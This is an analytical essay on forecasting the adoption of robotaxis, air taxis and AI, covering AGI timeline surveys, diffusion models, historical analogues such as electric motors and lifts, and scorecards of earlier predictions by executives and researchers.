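Waymo already has a large share of the market in the places it serves. According to Știrile ProTV's *Robotaxiurile încep să muște serios din piața Uber*, the market research firm Yipit estimated that in June 2026 Waymo took 15% of ride-hailing spending in San Francisco, 15% in Los Angeles and 16% in Phoenix, down from 16%, 17% and 19% in January. The estimates measure spending rather than rides and count only trips that start and end inside Waymo's service area. The drop may not mean that Waymo has reached a ceiling, because it had stopped using freeways in June and its share tends to dip when it expands into new neighbourhoods. Even a 15% share in every American city would be below the threshold, so robotaxi companies have to open in many more cities and win more of the market in each one.

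### When the panel expects AGI

In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of April and May 2026, the panel's median date for AGI was 2050. This date is conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance.

To remove that assumption, multiply by the chance that AGI arrives at all:

chance of AGI by year t = 0.8 × F(t)

where F(t) is the chance by year t if AGI arrives before 2100. The overall chance reaches 50% when F(t) is 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% at 2050 and the 75% at 2065, so a straight line between them gives about 2057. The same method moves the date with a 25% chance from 2039 to about 2042. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. If their answers are spread out like the experts', their overall median is about 2054.

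These results are approximate because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers, and there may be no panelist who holds both views. In a panel of three, for example, one member might be certain of AGI and expect it in 2090, another might give an 80% chance and a date of 2035, and the third might give a 20% chance and a date of 2050. The medians would again be 80% and 2050, but the members' overall dates would be 2090, around 2040 and never, with a median of 2090. People who think AGI is likely probably also expect it sooner, in which case the error is much smaller. The institute could avoid the problem by calculating an overall date for each panelist and then taking the median.

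The panel would probably give an earlier date today. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters twice rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where 8 means a technology as important as electricity. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The spring survey also closed six months before METR reported that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed.

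Panelists have also underestimated AI's progress on tests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected AI to score 33% on a difficult programming test by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did so soon after the survey closed in December 2025. The test had only 15 problems, so this result is weak evidence by itself, but it is a reason to treat 2057 as a late estimate.

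### How wording changes the answer

AI researchers' forecasts can depend heavily on how a question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but a 50% chance only by 2116 that machines could take over every occupation.

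The two dates are 69 years apart, although they should be close because an occupation is made up of tasks. The gap probably arises because people thinking about a whole job, such as a surgeon's, notice obstacles that they overlook when thinking about tasks in general. The panel's AGI question mixes the two approaches by asking about 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It is hard to guess how much the answer would change if the institute asked only about tasks or only about occupations.

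Legal details can matter just as much. The panel also forecast when AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous mathematical problems. Mayland noticed that the Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, recognises a solution only after at least two years have passed since publication, so he gave a probability of 2% for 2027 but 40% for 2030. Under this rule, a proof published in late 2026 could not count before late 2028, so a low forecast for 2027 could be correct even if AI had already done the mathematics.

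The institute misreported one of its survey questions. The question described three scenarios for AI in 2030, labelled slow, moderate and rapid progress, and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each one in 2030, but the institute's paper originally stated that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the critic titotal showed why the two questions can have different answers.

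Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress has a 23% chance. If it happens, the panelist is 90% sure that the panel will recognise it, but also sees a 20% chance that the panel will choose "rapid" when progress is slower. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36

which is much higher than the panelist's own 23%.

The actual question asked for a share of votes rather than a probability. If the panelist expects 90% of members to vote "rapid" if progress is rapid and 20% otherwise, the average is again 36%. But the panelist thinks a 20% vote is by far the more likely result, and might reasonably give that as the answer. At least one superforecaster admitted misreading the question, so nobody can be sure what the 23% means.

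The institute corrected both the paper and its launch announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. It had asked about votes because it can count them in 2030, when people may still disagree about whether progress was rapid. It also pointed out that its main findings did not depend on this question. That is a fair defence, though it would have been easy to ask for the panelist's own view as well, as titotal suggested.

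In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey*, Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, also objected that panelists had to choose among the three scenarios. Bouchard thought even the slow one was far too ambitious and gave it a chance below one in 1,000. In that scenario, AI can do about half of all freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots can load a dishwasher in some homes. AI has since passed eight hours on METR's programming tasks, so Bouchard was too pessimistic about software. The robots are a better example of why the slow scenario may be too ambitious. In late 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website where anyone can enter predictions, was that a reliable household robot would arrive in mid-2032, after the scenario's deadline.

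Metaculus also has a well-known question about general AI. To qualify, a system must be able to assemble a complicated model car as well as pass written tests. The panel's definition leaves out physical work, so someone who expects AI to master office work long before robots become dexterous should give a later date on Metaculus than to the panel.

The panel's AGI question has the voting problem too, because AGI counts as having arrived only when most panelists agree that it exists. They may take years to agree, especially if AI can do nearly every office job but still makes odd mistakes. The institute has committed to running the panel for at least three years, so a panelist who answers 2050 is also predicting the votes of people who have not yet joined.

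### Dates from the founders of AI laboratories

The people who run AI companies expect AGI much sooner. In August 2025, Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and head of Google DeepMind, expected AI with all human cognitive abilities in five to ten years, possibly closer to five. The Free Press Journal reported that by October 2026 he expected it within two to three years. His definition is demanding. He has suggested testing whether an AI that knew only the science of 1911 could work out general relativity.

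His co-founder Shane Legg gives an even earlier date for "minimal AGI", a less demanding milestone at which AI can do the kinds of thinking people typically can, but need not match experts. He gives it a 65% chance of arriving before 2028, an estimate that Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports is provisional. Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted in January 2025 that by 2026 or 2027 AI would be "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things". Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI during President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, but did not define the term when he gave the date.

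Differing definitions explain only part of the gap between the founders' forecasts and the panel's. Legg's minimal AGI could arrive in 2027 and still fall well short of a 90th-percentile lawyer or accountant. But if the panel's median were also right, AI would then need more than 20 years to go from typical human ability to the 90th percentile in every office occupation. A few occupations might take that long, but it would be a remarkable slowdown after the past three years' progress. The panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so the median expert disagrees with Hassabis.

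The founders have seen unreleased models that most panelists have not, which is a good reason to take their dates seriously. But they also raise money from investors who hope those dates are right, and nobody scores their statements in a way that penalises exaggeration. The AI Futures Project has no AI products to sell, yet its forecasters' dates are much closer to the founders' than to the panel's.

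## Historical analogues and adoption curves

Dan Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that before forecasting the robotaxi share, he looked at how quickly other technologies had spread. Many forecasters do the same, because past technologies show how long adoption took rather than how long people hoped it would take. The hard part is deciding which technologies are similar enough to compare.

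### Reference classes

The formal version of this method is reference-class forecasting, which *From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes in three steps. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds the spread of their outcomes, and decides where in that spread the new project belongs.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman worked on a school curriculum in Israel with a team whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. One of them, a curriculum expert, then recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished and that the others had taken seven to ten years. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team finished after eight years, and schools rarely used the result. The expert had known the record of similar projects but had ignored it in his first estimate.

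Governments use reference class forecasting mainly to correct construction budgets. Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues cite data on past railways in *Reference class forecasting* (2025) showing that planners must add 40% to the first estimate for an even chance of staying within budget, and 68% for a 90% chance. Most of the studies they review found that the method improved forecasts, though some did not. Nearly all of this evidence concerns construction costs, so it only indirectly supports using the method to forecast how fast a new technology will spread.

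The main weakness of reference class forecasting is the choice of class. A broad class mixes cases that have little in common, while a narrow one may contain too few cases to show the spread of outcomes. Flyvbjerg accepts that the choice is harder for unfamiliar technologies. According to Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman advised trying several classes and thinking harder if their results differed.

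Comparisons with famous technologies tend to leave out the failures. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (Langrené, Liu and colleagues, 2026) mentions the Dvorak keyboard of 1932, which was easier to use than the standard layout but never caught on. A forecaster who compares air taxis only with cars and computers has already assumed that air taxis will succeed.

### The logistic curve

Successful technologies usually spread slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they run out of new users. The simplest formula for this S-shape is the logistic curve:

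share = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed, and t0 is the date when the share reaches half of L. The ratio of the share already taken to the share still to come, share/(L − share), grows by the same factor every year. If L is 100%, this ratio is the odds.

The panel's starting figure for robotaxis was 0.27% of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024. If the odds (robotaxi trips divided by all other ride-hailing trips) double every year, they rise from about 0.0027 to 0.173 after six years, a share of 14.8%, and to 1.39 after nine years, a share of 58%. If the share itself doubles every year, it reaches 17.3% after six years, which was Mayland's forecast for 2030, and an impossible 138% after nine.

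The table repeats the calculation with lower ceilings, doubling share/(L − share) each year.

| Ceiling (L) | After 2 years | After 6 years | After 9 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 1.04% | 9.3% | 17.5% |
| 50% | 1.06% | 12.9% | 36.8% |
| 100% | 1.07% | 14.8% | 58.1% |
| None (plain doubling) | 1.08% | 17.3% | 138% |

After two years, the curves with ceilings of 20% and 100% are 0.03 percentage points apart. Estimates of Waymo's share in September 2026 run from 0.58% to 0.74%, a range five times as wide, so we cannot yet tell from the rides which ceiling is right. Mayland's expectation of "near full saturation eventually" is therefore a judgement about the market.

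The growth rate affects when robotaxis reach 20% of trips more than the ceiling does, unless the ceiling is close to 20% itself. If the odds double every year from late 2024, robotaxis reach 20% in 6.5 years with a ceiling of 100%, 6.9 years with a ceiling of 50% and 8.5 years with a ceiling of 25%. Waymo's California rides grew by 50% in the year to September 2026. If the odds grew at that rate from a share of 0.6% that month, robotaxis would not reach 20% until late 2035, even with a ceiling of 100%.

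Software can fit a ceiling to early adoption data, but the result is often misleading. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, warns that a fitted S-curve flattens as early and as low as the fitting procedure allows. Some researchers avoid this problem by choosing the ceiling themselves. For example, *Exponential Adoption of Battery Electric Cars* (2023) sets it to the total number of cars.

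### The Bass model

The Bass model, which marketing researchers have used since 1969, separates two reasons for adopting a product. Some people buy it on their own initiative, while others copy existing users. If F is the fraction of eventual adopters who have already adopted, then

growth rate of F = (1 − F) × (p + qF)

where p is the strength of independent adoption and q the strength of imitation. At the start F is zero and only p matters. As F rises, imitation takes over, until few people are left to persuade. If p is zero, the formula becomes a logistic curve. New adoption peaks after ln(q/p)/(p + q) years, so with p = 0.01 and q = 0.4 the peak comes after nine years, when just under half of the eventual adopters have joined.

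*The Limits to Learning a Diffusion Model* (Baek, Farias and colleagues, 2020) proves that early data can show little about the eventual size of a market. If N people will eventually adopt, a forecaster must observe on the order of N^(2/3) of them before any unbiased estimate of N becomes useful. For a market of a million, that is roughly 10,000 people. When adoption spreads by imitation, it grows exponentially at first, so going from one user to 10,000 takes two-thirds as long as going from one to a million. The forecaster therefore has to wait until about two-thirds of the way to the peak. The speed of imitation is much easier to estimate early.

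That result assumes the market follows the model exactly, which real markets don't do. *Accelerating the Adoption of Residential Solar Power Systems* (2026) fitted a Bass curve to early sales of solar panels and found that its predictions for later quarters were off by 47% on average, compared with 16% for a model of how households weigh up the purchase.

The Bass model also suits chatbots better than robotaxis. Anyone with a phone can start using a chatbot because a colleague does, but someone in Boston whose friend in Phoenix rides in Waymos has to wait until the company opens in Boston. Robotaxi growth therefore depends on permits and cars as well as on imitation. Forecasters with little data can borrow p and q from similar products, as *Predicting future insurance markets* (2026) notes, but they still have to decide which products are similar.

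### Electric motors in factories

Economists often compare AI with electricity. *The Dynamo and the Computer* (David, 1990) used the history of electric power to explain why computers had been spreading for years without much effect on measured productivity.

US factories probably first used electric motors in 1883, according to Devine's *From Shafts to Wires* (1983). The shares in the table come from horsepower figures that Atack and Bateman compiled in *Power in manufacturing*.

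| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Time for the odds to double, over the previous decade |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1899 | 4.5% | – |
| 1909 | 25% | 3.5 years |
| 1919 | 55% | 5.4 years |
| 1929 | 82% | 5.2 years |

Motors took about 35 years to supply half of factory power. Their early growth was a poor guide to later growth, since a logistic curve through the first two figures, with a ceiling of 100%, predicts 71% for 1919.

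The benefits took even longer to arrive because factories had been designed around steam. A single engine turned long shafts under the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. At first, owners only replaced the engine with an electric motor. Devine describes textile mills where one large motor drove more than a thousand looms through the old shafts. Later, owners gave each group of machines its own motor, and finally each machine. Once the shafts were gone, they could arrange machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and repair one department without stopping the others.

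David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, explain that it rarely paid to scrap a steam-era plant that still worked, and that electricity from utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. For some three decades, manufacturing output had grown less than 1% a year faster than the labour and capital used to produce it, but from 1919 to 1929 the gap was more than 5% a year. Electricity was only one of the causes. Mass immigration from Europe had ended and wages had risen sharply, which gave employers more reason to use their workers efficiently.

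A company that adds a chatbot to its existing procedures is much like a mill owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and changed nothing else. The comparison supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that reorganising work takes longer than buying the technology. But a company can change its software without putting up a new building, and AI, unlike a motor, can help with the redesign. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution* defends the parallel between electricity and computers against sceptics. Even if the parallel holds for AI, it cannot help to date AGI, because electrification did not depend on motors becoming as capable as a skilled worker.

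### Personal computers and the internet

Generative AI has spread faster than the internet or the personal computer did. By August 2024, 21 months after ChatGPT's launch, nearly 40% of US adults under 65 had used generative AI, according to the Harvard Gazette (2024). The internet had reached 20% after two years, and the personal computer had reached 20% after three.

Much of AI's lead over PCs in adoption comes from use at home. NBER's *Workplace Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 28% of workers used AI at work after two years, compared with 25% who used PCs at work after three. AI's lead is modest at work, which is the use that matters for the threshold of a fifth of US work hours.

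These comparisons count from each technology's first mass-market product, which for PCs means the IBM PC of 1981. PC adoption would look slower if counted from the Apple II in 1977, and AI adoption would look slower if counted from GPT-3 in 2020. The Decoder notes that PCs and the internet also cost more and needed more equipment than AI. An employer who bought a PC in 1984 was making a larger commitment than a worker who tries a free chatbot and may never use it again.

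More recent figures allow a rough forecast. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate Overall* reports that the share of working-age adults who use generative AI rose from 44.6% in the third quarter of 2024 to 61.8% in the second quarter of 2026. The odds that a working-age adult uses it doubled in those 21 months.

*The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2026) estimates that AI assisted between 1% and 7% of work hours in late 2024. If the odds that AI assists a given work hour also double every 21 months, the share would reach a fifth in late 2027 starting from 7%, in mid-2029 from 4%, and around the end of 2032 from 1%. AI-assisted hours could grow faster than the number of users, since existing users may find more uses for AI. But many jobs are mainly physical, so the share will probably level off well below 100%. Gallup's 2026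 figures, which suggest a share of only a few per cent so far, also make the 2027 date unlikely.

### Whether adoption lags have shortened

Comparisons between countries suggest that newer technologies spread faster. The economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn studied 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. On average, countries adopted a technology 45 years after its invention, but the lag was shorter for newer technologies.

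Comin and Martí Mestieri later found that poor countries had been catching up with rich ones in how soon a technology arrived, while falling further behind in how intensively they used it. Robotaxis could likewise appear in many countries within a few years but remain rare in most of them. Part of the shortening of adoption lags may also be an illusion, because researchers study technologies that have already spread, which leaves out any recent invention that will take 60 years to catch on.

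### Horses, cars and lifts

The car replaced the horse quickly by most standards. The United States had about 8,000 registered cars in 1900, 458,000 in 1910 and 8 million in 1920, a growth rate of 50% a year in the first decade and 33% in the second. Horses lasted much longer on farms than on city streets. Farms had roughly 26 million horses and mules in the late 1910s and still had about 3 million in 1960. Robotaxis may also take over one use, such as city taxi rides, decades before they matter for another.

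The car is probably too optimistic an analogy for robotaxis, though. A car took its owner further and faster than a horse could, while a robotaxi takes a passenger along the same streets as an ordinary taxi at about the same speed. Car makers could also sell to anyone with the money, without first mapping the buyer's city or getting a permit to operate there.

Automatic lifts are a closer match for self-driving cars, because they removed a paid driver from a trip that otherwise stayed the same. Some small apartment buildings had push-button lifts by about 1900, but large office buildings kept employing operators for another half-century. In 1945, a strike by New York's lift operators and other building staff showed owners how much they depended on these workers. Otis installed operatorless lifts in a large Dallas office building in 1950, and most operators' jobs disappeared over the next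 two decades or so. Owners reassured nervous passengers with emergency stop buttons and telephones, much as robotaxi companies let passengers call remote staff.

The history of lifts shows that a machine can work for decades before people stop paying someone to run it. Part of the delay was technical, because controlling a bank of lifts in a busy tower is much harder than running one in a small building. But lifts are a poor guide to how long it will take to make driverless cars reliable, because a lift moves in a closed shaft that one owner controls, while a car has to deal with roadworks, school buses and other drivers.

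### A benchmark for complex hardware

SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket shows how fast a company can expand the use of a complex machine when things go well. It flew 46 times in its first eight years and had flown 582 times by January 2026, eight years later. Brooks calculates growth of 38% a year and calls it very high for any complex technology. That rate tracks total launches to date rather than launches per year, so it is more comparable to growth in the size of a fleet than in weekly rides.

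Waymo's fleet has been growing faster than 38% a year, by about half in the 11 months to November 2026. To reach Goldman Sachs' forecast of 62,750 US robotaxis in 2030, a fleet of Waymo's present size would have to almost double every year for four years. At 38% a year, it would reach only about 16,000. Faster growth is possible because cars are much easier to mass-produce than rockets, though robotaxi operators, unlike SpaceX, need permission from new cities as they expand.

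If air taxis followed the Falcon 9's whole path, they would reach a thousand aircraft nearly 18 years after the first one entered service, or around 2045 if service begins in 2027. That is probably too slow, because air taxis are small and several companies are building them at once. However, about half of the Falcon 9's launches were for SpaceX's own Starlink internet satellites, and no air taxi company has a comparable source of guaranteed demand.

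A government that urgently wants a technology can deploy it much faster. Germany launched 3,172 armed V-2 rockets in the last eight months of the Second World War, but it did not have to make them safe for passengers or attract paying customers.

### Helicopter airlines

Companies have already tried to sell short flights over traffic. Starting in the 1950s, helicopter airlines in New York, Los Angeles and Chicago carried passengers between airports and into the city, at first with federal subsidies, which Congress ended in 1965. Two crashes in 1968 killed 44 people aboard Los Angeles Airways helicopters, and the company stopped flying within three years.

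New York Airways lasted longest of the three. It began carrying passengers in 1953 and later flew from the roof of the Pan Am Building in Manhattan. In May 1977, a helicopter's landing gear collapsed there while its rotors were turning. The blades killed four people on the roof, and a piece that fell to the street killed a pedestrian. The rooftop service closed permanently. In April 1979, another of the company's helicopters lost a tail rotor blade at Newark and crashed, killing three people, and the airline filed for bankruptcy the following month.

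These airlines had routes and customers much like those that Joby and Archer want. They also had a similar business problem, with expensive aircraft, few seats and high fixed costs. Their history shows how much a small operator can lose from one accident at a prominent landing site.

Electric vertical aircraft should have some advantages over helicopters. Their makers expect them to be much quieter, and a design with many propellers should survive the kind of failure that caused the Newark crash. But extra propellers would not have prevented the Pan Am accident, because the landing gear broke. The helicopter airlines flew certified aircraft from the start, so their history is evidence about whether air taxis can stay in business after certification, but not about when certification will come.

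### The tiltrotor

The nearest precedent for certifying electric vertical aircraft is the tiltrotor, which takes off like a helicopter and then tilts its rotors forward to fly like an airplane. The military V-22 Osprey first flew in 1989 and was ready for combat in 2007. Bell and Boeing announced a civil tiltrotor in 1996. That aircraft, now the Leonardo AW609, first flew in 2003, and a crash in 2015 killed both test pilots. In 2024, 21 years after its first flight, the AW609 still had no FAA type certificate.

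Like Joby's S4, the AW609 is a powered-lift aircraft for which the FAA had no ready-made rules. But the AW609 is larger, and its engines drive two big rotors through complicated gearboxes. It also changed hands, and no owner depended on it for survival. Joby has far more reason to hurry, and the FAA has since written rules and guidance for powered-lift aircraft.

The two tiltrotors are a reason to take much later dates for a US air taxi certificate seriously, especially if one of the leading makers has a fatal accident during testing. But two cases are too few to give a useful spread of outcomes, so they are not a good reason to move the most likely date away from 2028.

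## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasts about AI, driverless cars and air taxis can now be checked because their target dates have arrived. Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, while companies expected far too much of driverless cars and air taxis.

### AI forecasts since 2025

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts came closer but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic. When they promised something within six months, it usually took six to 18 months.

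| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
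| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematical problems whose answers a program can check. Todd expected AI to score 97% on it in 2030, which was more optimistic than most of the expert panel. An S-curve through Todd's two forecasts reaches 94% in spring 2030, and AI reached that score about three and a half years earlier.

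The largest miss was in research mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of those problems in September 2026. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two main reasons for these errors. First, AI progress sped up in 2024 and the faster trend continued, but Todd's forecasts were often halfway between the old trend and the new one. Second, Todd misread low scores. If a score grows exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a model that fails nearly every problem may be only a few steps from solving most of them.

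Todd made only five of the formal forecasts, and three of the outcomes fell within Todd's stated ranges. The misses are related, because one unexpectedly fast trend would raise most test scores at once. The conclusion supports Todd's earlier public argument that AGI might arrive by 2030. However, Todd also reports a forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026, which may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

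A larger group did better on tests. Epoch AI scored 421 people's forecasts of where AI would stand at the end of 2025. Most of them had some experience in AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030.

| Measure at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; a human expert scores 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 88% | 80.9% |
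| Cybench (computer security) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

Their FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was almost exact, and it was higher than Todd's forecast for a year later. Their revenue forecast was far too low. The survey had given them an out-of-date starting figure, but even tripling the correct figure of $6.4 billion would have produced a forecast of only $19.2 billion.

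Those who expected AGI after 2030 forecast the test scores slightly better than those who expected it sooner, though the difference could be chance. This makes it hard to use short-term accuracy to decide whose AGI dates to trust. Two people can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about AGI, because they disagree about what the scores mean.

### AI forecasts that came too early

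AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 famous AI predictions, five of which had been settled by August 2026. Only Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 had come true. The failures included Elon Musk's forecast of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The list was deliberately limited to the loudest forecasts, so one in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts succeed. It also counts a prediction that comes true a year late as a failure, whereas Todd would treat that as a modest error.

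The oldest failed forecast on the list is about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical scans. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize, said hospitals should stop training them because AI would "obviously" do better within five years. A fuller quotation in The New Republic shows he allowed for ten. Both deadlines have passed, and the number of US radiologists rose by 17% between 2014 and 2023. An economist quoted by Fortune (2026) puts growth over the past decade closer to 10% and says there is a huge shortage of radiologists.

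In a June 2026 interview, *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*, Hinton gave two reasons for the mistake. First, demand for scans is elastic. AI helps radiologists read each scan faster and more cheaply, so hospitals order more scans instead of employing fewer radiologists. Second, he did not know what most radiologists do. He had been thinking of a former student who disliked dealing with people and had found a job that involved only reading scans. Most radiologists have other duties too, such as discussing treatment with patients.

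Hinton was much more accurate about the technology. Knowable Magazine (2026) credits him with foreseeing AI that matches or exceeds radiologists' performance. He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, but calls his forecast "way early". He had earlier said that he meant only image analysis (Stempniak, *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). That is a weak defence, because it makes sense to stop training radiologists only if the whole job will disappear. A doctor writing in The New Republic knows people who chose other careers because of such predictions.

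### Promised dates for driverless cars

The columnist Hiltzik recalls in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* that, until 2017, carmakers and ride-hailing companies were promising self-driving cars by 2022 at the latest. Since March 2017, Brooks (2023) has kept a list of executives' predictions. By January 2026, the target dates for 18 of the 20 predictions had passed, and Brooks judged that none had come true.

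| Company and date | Promise | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, October 2015 | A car capable of full autonomy in about three years | Some Austin rides with no employee aboard from January 2026 |
| Ford, August 2016 | A ride-hailing car with no steering wheel by 2021 | Argo AI, which was developing Ford's system, closed in 2022 |
| General Motors, November 2017 | A robotaxi service in big cities in 2019 | Cruise sold driverless rides in San Francisco from June 2022 and closed in 2024 |
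| Waymo, early 2018 | Driverless rides for the public in 2018 | Service began that December with staff at the wheel, and became driverless for the public in October 2020 |
| Tesla, April 2019 | More than a million robotaxis in 2020 | First rides in June 2025, with an employee aboard |

When a promise comes true late, one can measure the slip per year elapsed as

slip rate = (actual date − promised date) / (actual date − date of the promise)

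A rate of 0 means the company was on time, and a rate near 1 means the promised date slipped by almost a year for every year that passed. Three of the five promises eventually came true, at least in a limited form.

| Promise | Wait promised | Actual wait | Slip per year elapsed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tesla, 2015 | 3.0 years | 10.3 years | 0.71 |
| General Motors, 2017 | 2.1 years | 4.5 years | 0.53 |
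| Waymo, 2018 | 0.8 years | 2.6 years | 0.69 |

The forecasts slipped by an average of 0.64 years, or nearly eight months, for each year that passed. The actual waits were two to three and a half times as long as the companies had promised. These figures understate the delays because they leave out the two promises that nobody has kept and count small services as success. Tesla's robotaxis had driven 3.3 million miles unsupervised by October 2026, less than Waymo's fleet was driving each week in February.

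Waymo's forecasts have been more reliable since it had a working service to expand. It added Austin and Atlanta in 2025 as planned, and its promise of five more cities for 2026 proved too modest. Tesla said in October 2025 that it would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year, but cut this to about 60 within weeks.

Disappointment can also make people too cautious. Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, hoped driverless cars would be so common by 2020 that his son would not need a driving licence. Brooks noted that Urmson later expected them to join the roads gradually over 30 to 50 years. Robotaxis reached 15 US cities much sooner than that, though private driverless cars may well take that long.

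### Promised dates for air taxis

Air taxi dates have slipped at a similar rate. After buying Uber's air taxi division in 2021, Joby aimed to start service in 2024, according to AIN. Its target is now 2027, so the date has slipped three years over five or six years, or 0.5 to 0.6 years per year. In the past year it slipped by a full year.

Companies also promise less than they did, so these rates understate the delay. Uber planned a commercial service, while the flights Archer plans for 2027 under its demonstration permit would be free.

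Market forecasts were no more accurate. Brooks recalls a 2022 prediction that air taxis would bring in $1.5 billion worldwide in 2025, and puts the actual revenue from flights at zero.

### Rodney Brooks's predictions

Brooks published dated predictions on 1 January 2018 and has scored them every year since. In most of them, he predicts that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year. In others, he gives a year by which it will happen or predicts that it will not happen before 2050.

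| Prediction | Date | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo is in 15 cities |
| Driverless taxis that stop anywhere within part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo had a similar service in San Francisco by 2024 |
| Electric cars make up 30% of US car sales | No earlier than 2027 | Under 8.5% in 2025 |
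| Anyone in the US with enough money can buy a flying car | No earlier than 2036 | Not yet |
| AI's "next big thing" after deep learning | Between 2023 and 2027 | Brooks counts large language models, from 2023 |
| A robot that seems as intelligent as a dog | No earlier than 2048 | Not yet |

Brooks thinks his predictions have held up well and were, if anything, a little too optimistic. He was right that driverless taxis would spread slowly and that flying cars were far off, when many executives were promising that both would arrive soon. He defined a flying car as one that can also drive on roads, so successful air taxis would not prove him wrong. The score he gives his AI predictions is generous, because large language models are themselves a form of deep learning.

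The hardest case is Waymo in San Francisco. In January 2025 Brooks wrote that Waymo's service there looked and felt like the one he had predicted for 2032 at the earliest. Because remote staff help the cars, he put the service in a new category, "hemming and hawing", for products that look like what companies promised but work differently, instead of counting his forecast as a plain miss.

In a discussion of *Predictions Scorecard, 2025 January 01* (2025) on the technology site Hacker News, one reader suspected that Brooks would not accept any Waymo service as self-driving as long as its cars could call for help. Another thought "no earlier than" dates were too easy to get right, because a prediction of flying cars no earlier than 2025 would still be correct if they arrived in 2060. A defender replied that the dates were meant to counter the executives' promises, which were far too early.

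The second objection is correct about what the record can prove. A "no earlier than" prediction is wrong only if the event happens before the given date, so Brooks's successes show that the promises were wrong, but not that he knew when things would happen. His predictions that something would happen by a certain date are a harder test, and he has done worse on them. He expected a major city to ban human drivers from a sizeable area by 2031, and now thinks this is in "grave danger" of not happening.

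Whether remote staff should disqualify Waymo depends on how much they do. In January 2026, Brooks wrote that people believed remote staff stepped in every few miles. None of the seven companies that answered a senator's questions disclosed the rate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). Waymo's California filings have since shown that staff help a stopped car about once every 200 miles, excluding any advice they give to moving cars.

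Staffing figures also suggest that Brooks's rate was too high. Waymo (2026) reports about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for 400,000 rides and four million miles a week. That is less than two minutes of an assistant's time per ride. If the cars needed help every three miles, each assistant would have to answer nearly two requests a minute, day and night. Waymo told Hiltzik that assistants choose between options the car offers and cannot drive it.

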